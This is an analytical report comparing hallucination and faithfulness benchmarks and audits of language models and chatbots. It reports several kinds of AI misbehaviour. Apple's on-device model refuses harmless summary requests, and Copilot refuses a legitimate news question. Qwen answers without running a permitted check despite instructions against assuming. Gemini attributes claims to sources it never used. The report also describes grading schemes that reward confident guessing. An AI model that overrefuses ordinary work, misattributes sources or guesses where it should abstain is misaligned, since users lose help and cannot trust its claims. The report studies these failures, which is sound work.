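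| Model | FACTS Grounding score | Share of responses that failed | Vectara hallucination rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 25.8% | |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 30.4% | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 31.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 38.2% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 45.3% | over 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 70.7% | |

On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points lower than GPT-5. Most of the scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, so chance would not explain either drop. Newer models are evidently not always more faithful to a document. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the leaderboard with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. That is only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in December.

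The two tests differ in several ways that affect the failure rate. A model writing a summary can leave out any detail it is unsure of, but a model answering a question about a document must address whatever the question asks. A FACTS response fails if it contains one unsupported claim, while HHEM gives the whole summary a single score, which may stay above 0.5 despite a small unsupported addition. FACTS also counts vague responses as failures, while Vectara passes them unless they are open refusals, which it leaves out.

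The fourth difference is judge error. Correcting for it as described earlier lowers Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 31% to about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 40%. Vectara's 13.6% is within that range, so the real gap between the two tests' results for this model may be smaller than the gap between their headline figures.

A model's score on Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark can depend heavily on the judges, which changed between its two versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3% on a public list that apparently used the first version, but 69.9% on the same prompts with the new judges. After each score is corrected for its own judges' errors, both imply that roughly a quarter of the model's responses were ungrounded. This agreement may be partly luck, since the correction for the original judges multiplies any error in the score by about eight. Still, a 15-point drop in the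 published score doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

### Summaries, answers and descriptions of data

FaithJudge, another Vectara project, keeps the judge and the counting rule the same across tasks, which makes the effect of the task easier to see. Before rating a response, its judge, o3-mini, receives human annotations of other models' responses to the same source. On the contentious summaries in FaithBench, this raised balanced accuracy to 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best of the other methods in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

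Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) gives results for 46 models on 511 sources. The models summarise articles, answer questions from supplied passages, and write an overview of a local business from structured data and customer reviews. In every task, the instructions forbid outside knowledge and inference.

| Model | FaithBench summaries (72) | RAGTruth summaries (150) | Question answering (139) | Data to text (150) | All tasks |
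|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.4% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| o3, medium effort | 36.1% | 19.3% | 9.4% | 15.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45.8% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 61.1% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 75.3% | 38.4% |

Question answering produced the fewest failures. All 46 models failed less often on it than on turning data into text, and 41 failed less often on it than on RAGTruth summaries. The instructions probably explain part of this, because a model has more chances to fail when it makes more claims. The question-answering task asks for a concise answer, which may contain only one or two claims, while the data-to-text task asks for a business overview that covers the important details and the main points of the reviews.

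The difference between tasks is much larger for some models than for others. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and GPT-4o each failed seven times on question answering. On turning data into text, Phi-4-mini failed 113 times out of 150 and GPT-4o 30 times. Someone choosing a model to answer questions from short passages might reasonably pick Phi-4-mini because it is cheaper. The overall failure rates, 38.4% for Phi-4-mini and 15.9% for GPT-4o, would be a poor guide to that decision.

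The choice of articles affects the rate. On summaries, GPT-4o's rate is four times as high for FaithBench as for RAGTruth, although the task and instructions are the same. FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors disagreed most about the summaries. The RAGTruth sources are also harder than average, because *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* dropped any source on which none of the six models in that collection had hallucinated. FaithJudge's rates therefore probably overstate how often these models fail on ordinary material. FaithJudge also counts a response as hallucinated if it fails to summarise the article meaningfully.

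*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also compared two rankings of ten models with a ranking based on human labels. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human labels, and the original Vectara leaderboard ordered 16 differently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the leaderboard, since the human labels cover only FaithBench articles, which were selected using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. Still, a ranking that reverses about a third of the pairs is weak evidence for preferring one model to another. Anyone can check FaithJudge's responses and verdicts because they are public, unlike the leaderboard's articles.

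### Sources that do not settle the question

In the tests above, the source nearly always contains enough to complete the request. In real use, people often ask for more than the available material covers. The model should then answer the part it can and leave the rest unanswered, but graders can't record whether it did so if they give the whole answer a single verdict.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, judged each part of an answer separately. He wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software that applies for jobs. One question covers whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the payment covers the family. He paired each question with six sets of reference material that covered different parts of it, and designed the incomplete sets to invite an unsupported conclusion. One set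 says that the surcharge is compulsory and that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but leaves out what that entitlement is, so a careless reader might conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

A judge model then gave every part one of six verdicts:

| Does the material cover the part? | Acceptable | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answer | Answer with an added unsupported claim, or unnecessary withholding |
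| No | Correct withholding | Unsupported claim |

The sixth verdict, refusal for safety or policy reasons, applies to either kind of part. Mohammadi kept it separate so that a model could not look careful just by refusing often. A hedge does not excuse an unsupported claim, and an added claim counts even if it is true.

Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each of the 30 cases five times. When the instructions supplied the material without restricting the models to it, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part, and the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. With this sentence added, Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did support, up from 1%, while Haiku withheld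 none.

This result affects how far the leaderboard rates apply to real products. FACTS Grounding, FaithJudge and Vectara's board all instruct the model to use only the source. If a company supplies documents to its assistant but omits that instruction, its users could see far more unsupported claims than any of the three tests predicts. Some of those claims may be true and useful, but in immigration advice a figure from the model's memory may be out of date, and the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the supplied material.

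The stricter instruction did not eliminate a subtler failure, overstating the source material. For example, the material might say that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, and the model answers that the required score is 6.5. With Haiku as the judge, 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added claim under the stricter instruction. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same answers, the figures rose to 17% and 19%. Without the stricter instruction, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama when Haiku was the judge, but there was no clear difference when Sonnet was the judge.

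RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness measure, could not replace these judges. It counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the sentence has no basis in the source material. Mohammadi scored 20 responses with it, and none received full marks, including five in which he had found no unsupported claims. A product team that optimised for such a score would discourage its model from declining to answer when it should.

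The study is a pilot, and its exact percentages deserve little weight. One person wrote all the cases and did all the hand labelling, both judges came from the same developer, and Haiku's 71% has a 95% interval of 55% to 86%. But the fall after the added instruction is far too large for these problems to explain, at least for these two models and this kind of question.

When the source is incomplete, a model with tools can also look up what is missing. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether two models would do so. Each task showed a table of five candidates, with one relevant value missing, and asked whether exactly one candidate qualified. The instructions said that a missing value meant "unknown", prohibited assumptions, and allowed one tool call that would reveal the value. The model could name a candidate or state that the table did not establish one.

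Qwen3-32B made the call to check the missing value in 469 of 512 first responses, and Gemma 4 31B made it in all 512. Qwen gave a final answer without checking in 39 responses, and 33 of those answers were unsupported (85% of the 39, or 6.4% of all 512). Each of the 33 named a candidate although the missing value could have changed the answer.

The failures were also inconsistent between runs. Bronder ran 256 prompts twice each, with different random seeds, and 31 of them produced at least one unsupported claim. For 29 of the 31, only one of the two runs failed, so a test that ran each prompt once would have missed nearly half of the affected prompts. In one failed run, Qwen correctly wrote in its reasoning that the missing value could make a second candidate qualify. It then ruled that candidate out because it could not confirm the value, even though the instructions had prohibited that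 assumption.

In a separate experiment with 64 incomplete tables, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, 11 of which happened to be right. A grader who only checked the answers against the hidden values would have counted ten failures instead of 21.

Bronder then returned to the 33 unsupported claims and continued each conversation in three ways. When the tool returned a value that ruled out Qwen's answer, Qwen always withdrew the answer, and when the value supported the answer, Qwen always kept it. When the tool returned a response of the same length with no information, Qwen changed none of its answers, so the extra turn alone did not cause the withdrawals.

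In the experiment with 64 tables, an automatic rule made the missing call whenever Qwen had answered too early. The 21 extra calls corrected all ten wrong answers and provided support for the 11 that had been right by luck. To decide whether a call was necessary, the rule tried every possible value of the missing field and checked whether the correct answer changed. This method works for a small table but has no obvious equivalent for a contract or a medical record.

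Both kinds of table were artificial, and the two models used different prompts and tool formats. Bronder says the figures do not estimate how often the failure occurs in deployed systems. Gemma's perfect record also does not show that Gemma models in general always check. The tests still show that a model can skip an easy, permitted check even when its instructions rule out guessing.

### Whether reasoning models do worse

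In Vectara's late-2025 results, five models that write out their reasoning before they answer (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1) all had hallucination rates above 10%, while the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. This suggests that such models are less faithful to a source, but they also differ from the leaders in many other respects, including size and training.

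One possible explanation is that reasoning itself causes the unsupported statements, perhaps because a model that works through a document draws more inferences and then includes them in the summary. If so, the same model should do worse when it reasons more. Vectara's FaithJudge results include six models tested at more than one level of reasoning. The Claude models ran with and without reasoning, and the OpenAI models ran at low, medium and high effort.

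| Model | No reasoning, or low effort | Medium effort | Reasoning on, or high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.6% | | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | | 18.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | | 16.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| o4-mini | 28.0% | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| o3-mini | 11.9% | 11.5% | 12.5% |

More reasoning did not consistently raise the failure rate. The largest change was an improvement by Claude Opus 4, which failed on 100 of the 511 sources without reasoning and on 72 with it. Chance could account for most of the other differences. The OpenAI comparison is less decisive than the Claude one because the OpenAI models still reason even at low effort.

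Longer summaries are another possible cause, because they contain more claims. Vectara's limited data do not support this. In its August 2025 table, summaries averaged 87 words for Finix-S1-32B and 65 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet Finix had a slightly lower hallucination rate. However, nearly all the summaries in that table passed, so an effect of length would be hard to detect. The much longer summaries on Vectara's new board would provide a better test.

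The kind of task may matter more. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, hallucinated in 30.0% of its RAGTruth summaries, compared with 13.3% for the team's ordinary model of the same size, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two had identical rates on question answering, and QwQ did slightly better at turning data into text. A leaderboard that tests only summaries, as Vectara's does, would therefore make QwQ look much worse than a broader test would. But two other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the lowest rates of all on the same summary task, at 4.7%.

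The texts in RAGTruth and FaithBench are fairly short, so reasoning may still do harm on long documents. FACTS Grounding does include long documents, and Cheng and colleagues found reasoning models at both ends of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and GPT-5 scored 69.6%, while o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini scored 29.3%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 45.6%. How a developer trains a particular model appears to matter more than whether the model reasons. A stronger test would be to run the same model with reasoning on and off over Vectara's longest articles, and report the rate per claim as well as per summary.

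## Tests of recall and web search

When a user supplies no document, the model has to answer from memory or search the web. Testers check short factual answers against reference answers written in advance. For longer answers, they can tell the model to cite its sources, then check whether each cited page supports the claim attached to it. In recent tests of these kinds, the share of wrong or unsupported results ranges from about 2% to over 90%, depending largely on whether the model can search and how readily it declines to answer.

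### Reference answers and grades

The grader, usually a language model, marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The method assumes that the reference answers are right, but a few are wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so GPT-5's score of 95.1% with reasoning and web search is close to the practical maximum.

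*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth grade, partially correct. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, with a reference answer of 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without a table counts as not attempted. The rules can be strict. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" is incorrect.

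Another example is a question about which philosopher proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and this is graded "not attempted". A hedged answer that includes the correct name can therefore get the same grade as a refusal.

The share of questions graded "not attempted" is the *hedging rate*. It combines warranted abstentions with evasive answers.

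### Recall and search in the FACTS suite

The FACTS suite includes a recall test, FACTS Parametric, and a web search test, FACTS Search. The recall test has 2,104 questions on subjects that many users look up, such as a musician's home town or the boiling point of a chemical. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the answers were probably in the models' training data. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which need several steps, such as finding the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Cheng and colleagues dropped questions that certain models could already answer, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

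The table gives the results from December 2025. "Right when attempted" leaves out the questions on which the model hedged.

| Model | Recall: right | Recall: hedged | Recall: right when attempted | Search: right | Search: hedged | Search: right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 73.1% |
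| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 63.6% | 75.3% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 74.8% | 7.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 64.6% | 3.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 11.3% | 48.7% | 62.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 29.9% | 47.4% | 65.0% | 26.9% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 32.3% | 60.0% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
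| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 88.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 31.3% | 42.2% | 69.8% | 22.2% | 89.7% |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 22.9% | 66.2% | 7.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 37.2% | 66.3% | 22.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 18.4% | 67.3% | 20.9% | 85.0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast have almost the same accuracy on the recall test, but GPT-5 mini hedges far more often when it doesn't know the answer. It hedged on 67.6% of the questions and was wrong on about 16%, while Grok 4 Fast hedged on 14.4% and was wrong on about 70%. GPT-5 mini also gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, which was wrong on about 22%. But Gemini 3 Pro is much more useful for most purposes, because it gave nearly five times as many right answers. Under the scoring rule of Kalai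 and colleagues, GPT-5 mini scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 10 points.

Cheng and colleagues highlight a closer pair, o3 and GPT-5. o3 is 1.3 percentage points more accurate, but GPT-5 hedged more and answered about 31% of the questions wrong, compared with 41% for o3. GPT-5 would rank first if each wrong answer were penalized by more than about 0.13 of the credit for a correct one.

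The models differ less in accuracy when they can search, ranging from 60.0% to 83.8%, compared with 15.7% to 76.4% on recall. A small model with a search engine can match a large one. GPT-5 mini's hedging rate fell to 22.5%, but seven of the 15 models hedged more on the search questions than on the recall questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 5.1% to 21.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 1.4% to 4.4%. The two tests use different questions, so these changes do not measure the effect of search alone.

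A hedge on the search test is more likely to be evasive, since three people had used Google to confirm each reference answer. The information was therefore online, though the search engine supplied to the models may not always have returned it. On this test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the smallest share of wrong answers, about 8%, but hedged on more than a fifth of the questions. (Cheng and colleagues give its search accuracy as 74.5% in one place and 69.8% in another. Only the lower figure fits its hedging rate.)

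### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs a recall test called AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models have no search tool and are told that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. Version 1.1 appeared in October 2026 and, according to Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version even though the models have not changed.

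With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the test reports three figures:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Like the rate in *MedMemoryBench*, the hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of failures, not of all answers.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for autumn 2026, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 22% of the questions wrong. The remaining 10% were abstentions or partial answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which is about 22 / 32, or 69%.

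The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. On the first version of the test, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. It was therefore wrong on 86% of the other 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions, which is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website Live in the Future reports about 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one, but it divides 86 by 57, and those percentages have different denominators.

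The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered every question it had left unanswered or answered only in part. It would then be right on 78% of the questions and wrong on 22%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer. In the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, accuracy contributes up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Fable 5.1's total from these two measures would therefore fall from about 8.4 points to 7.8.

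Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current page, at 4%. The page does not show its accuracy, but Argon does not have one of the three highest net scores, so its score can be no higher than Fable 5.1's 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it therefore answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. It was wrong on between 2% and 4% of all questions, and left about half or more without a full answer. Argon gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1, but also far fewer right ones.

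A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1's share of right answers was about nine points higher and its share of wrong answers 17 points higher, so it is the better choice only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. Argon has a lower hallucination rate than Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confuses that rate with the net score when it describes Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate.

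### Citations that do not support the claim

HalluHard tests longer answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

In the three subjects other than programming, a judge checks up to five claims from each answer. It looks up the cited work and reads the full text, including PDFs, where it can. A claim fails if the judge cannot find the work, if the citation describes it wrongly, or if the work does not support the claim. In programming, the judge fails the whole answer if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the other three subjects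 to limit the cost.

| Model | Average | Legal | Medical | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
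| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |

The 30% figure for Opus 4.5 is an average of three shares of claims and one share of whole answers, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes it as a share of "cases". The share of legal, research and medical answers with at least one bad claim must be higher than the share of claims that are bad. If 30% of claims failed independently, about 83% of answers with five claims would contain a failure.

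Web search helped much more in some subjects than in others. It cut Opus 4.5's failure rate on research and medical questions by about two thirds, but it did not improve GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions or Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report separately how often the reference and the content failed. The two overlap, because a claim with an invented reference usually fails on content too. Subtracting the rate of reference failures from the total failure rate gives the share of claims whose reference was sound but did not support them.

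| Model, research questions | Reference missing or wrong | Reference sound, claim unsupported | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved how often Opus 4.5 cited a real paper that did not support its claim, but hardly changed this for GPT-5.2. With search, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims still had this problem. A user who only checks that the link works would miss all of these errors.

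One likely cause is that the models could not open linked PDFs, so they cited papers they had not read in full. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT cited more research papers. This may explain part of the gap between the two models, since encyclopedia pages are easier for a model to read and check claims against.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two people annotated just over 120 claims from ten research answers, and the judge's labels matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content. The content figures could therefore be off by several points, but it is clear that bad references nearly disappeared.

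Errors can also spread through a conversation. In the subjects with citations, failure rates rose from turn to turn, and between 3% and 20% of a model's incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, failure rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. A test of single-turn questions would miss both effects.

### Obscure facts and false premises

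The high rates on HalluHard don't show whether models invent answers about anything unfamiliar or only about things they have partly learned. Fan and colleagues tried to find out which with 350 short questions. Some were about obscure but real items, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations or works by little-known artists in local galleries, and others were about papers and artworks that the researchers had made up. Models usually declined to answer about the invented items but often gave wrong answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains enough about obscure items for models to attempt an answer, but too little for them to get it right.

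This pattern does not hold for every model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the language model that Apple supplies for use in apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. The audit covers the general model available to developers, not the specialised versions for which Apple publishes results.

The researchers asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that does not exist. Apple's model declined to answer or challenged the premise in 34 cases and confidently made up an answer in the other 76 (69.1%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 77%). Gemma 3 4B made up answers to 26.4% of the same questions, Llama 3.2 3B to 12.7% and Ministral 3B to 7.3%. Apple's model refused only one of 150 answerable control questions (0.7%), but it refused 57 of 310 harmless requests for summaries (18.4%),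 while the other three models refused none. Apple's more permissive safety setting made almost no difference. Because the model did refuse harmless requests, its made-up answers cannot be explained by tuning to avoid all refusals.

The grading rules affect the comparison between models. A response counted as a confident invention only if the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Apple's model almost always did, averaging about 99 on factual questions. Another model could invent the same answer with a stated confidence of 70 and not be counted. The grader also recognised challenges to a premise by matching a fixed list of patterns, so it could mistake an unusually worded challenge for an invention.

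Users would have little chance of spotting the errors. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 visible features, including length, hedging words and stated confidence. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It worked better to generate five answers to each question and withhold the result when they disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this reduced confident inventions from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 ordinary factual questions, the published percentages imply that wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, but right answers also fell from 44 to 24. The method left 72% of these factual questions unanswered and required five times as much computation.

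### Do grading schemes reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests are partly responsible for these errors. Most tests report accuracy, which counts both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when it does not know, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it scores about 64% and gives about 360 wrong answers. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

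Kalai and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next word creates a tendency to err, even when the training text contains no errors, and that tests then discourage developers from training that tendency out. They propose penalising wrong answers more than abstentions, as AA-Omniscience does with its net score.

Some of the evidence fits the argument that models learn when to guess from accuracy scores. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, models guessed about obscure items, where a guess is sometimes right, but abstained on invented ones, where any guess is wrong. A simpler explanation is that models can recognise a completely unfamiliar name. Apple's model invented answers to false-premise questions, which is harder to reconcile with the argument because doing so earns no points on any test. The model may have learned a general habit of answering, or it may be too small to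 detect the false premises.

All developers face much the same accuracy tests, yet GPT-5 mini hedged on 67.6% of the FACTS recall questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 1.4%. The incentive these tests create therefore does not determine how often a model abstains, and developers evidently have considerable freedom to choose that rate.

Changing the scoring rule for a finished model may do little to reduce guessing. Each model tested on AA-Omniscience is told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that Gemini 3 Flash still had a hallucination rate of 91%. An instruction alone therefore cannot be relied on to stop guessing. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' argument, which concerns the effect of scores on training.

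A penalty for wrong answers can also reward too much caution. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have had a net score of 0 on the first version of their test, enough for fourth place among 36 models. They suggest reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.5, which would lower the chance of being right that makes an answer worthwhile from one in two to one in three. A model that refused everything would still score 0, but more of the others would score above it. The current Intelligence Index rewards refusals more. A model that never answered would get all 5 points for its hallucination rate, while one that was right on a third of the questions and wrong on the rest would get about 3.3 points for its accuracy and none for its hallucination rate.

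Developers may already be responding to such incentives. When version 1 of AA-Omniscience was new, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive net score and that the leader scored 13. The leader now scores 54 on a harder set of questions. Google's hallucination rates fell from 91% for Gemini 3 Flash to 4% for Argon, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the overall index partly to this decline. The change of questions probably explains little of the decline, since removing questions that models already answered correctly hardly affects a rate that excludes correct answers. The timing does not prove that the index caused the decline, because Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious, such as customer complaints.

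Scoring by accuracy or with a fixed penalty doesn't reward a model for expressing the right amount of doubt. "Probably Carl Ginet, but check" is more useful than a confident wrong name or a refusal, but a grader has to put it in one of the same few classes. A test could require a probability with each answer and score how well the probabilities match the results. The audit of Apple's model suggests that such a test would be hard, since a model that reports 99% confidence in nearly everything would score very badly.

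## Outside audits of public chatbots and search assistants

Outside auditors question a chatbot or search assistant in the form the public uses, so their results reflect the whole product, including its search and filters, and not just the model. Repeating an audit can also reveal changes that the company never announced. In the 2025 audits that counted refusals, the products refused less than 1% of the time. Failure rates in 2025 and 2026 ranged from under 10% of answers to more than half, depending mainly on whether the auditors checked the final answer, its sources or every claim in it.

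### Sourcing errors and factual errors in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large audit of news answers organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written each one. They called an issue "significant" if it materially affected the answer, for example because an error could mislead the reader.

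The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The table breaks these rates down by assistant. Its accuracy column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
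|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest factual errors, so its 76% rate is a poor measure of how often its answers were false. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be considerably lower, at about 34%.

Sourcing problems included links to pages that did not support the claim and answers with no link at all. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also often credited a broadcaster without evidence. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini listed the causes "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC.

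The wording of the questions may have encouraged these unverifiable attributions. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have claimed to use the requested sources without doing so. But the other assistants received the same instruction, and none made such attributions in more than 4% of answers, compared with 54% for Gemini.

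Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. In a response to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Copilot called a major story about a doctor accused of abusing patients "off-limits". This refusal probably came from a safety filter, which a test of the underlying model might never trigger. The toolkit BBC/EBU published with the study lists refusing a legitimate news question as an error.

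However, the 0.5% excludes vague replies. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot said that Brexit had helped Britain avoid some of them but did not explain the calculation. The study discusses this evasive answer as a lack of context. The true rate of evasive answers must therefore be higher than 0.5%, though the published figures do not show by how much.

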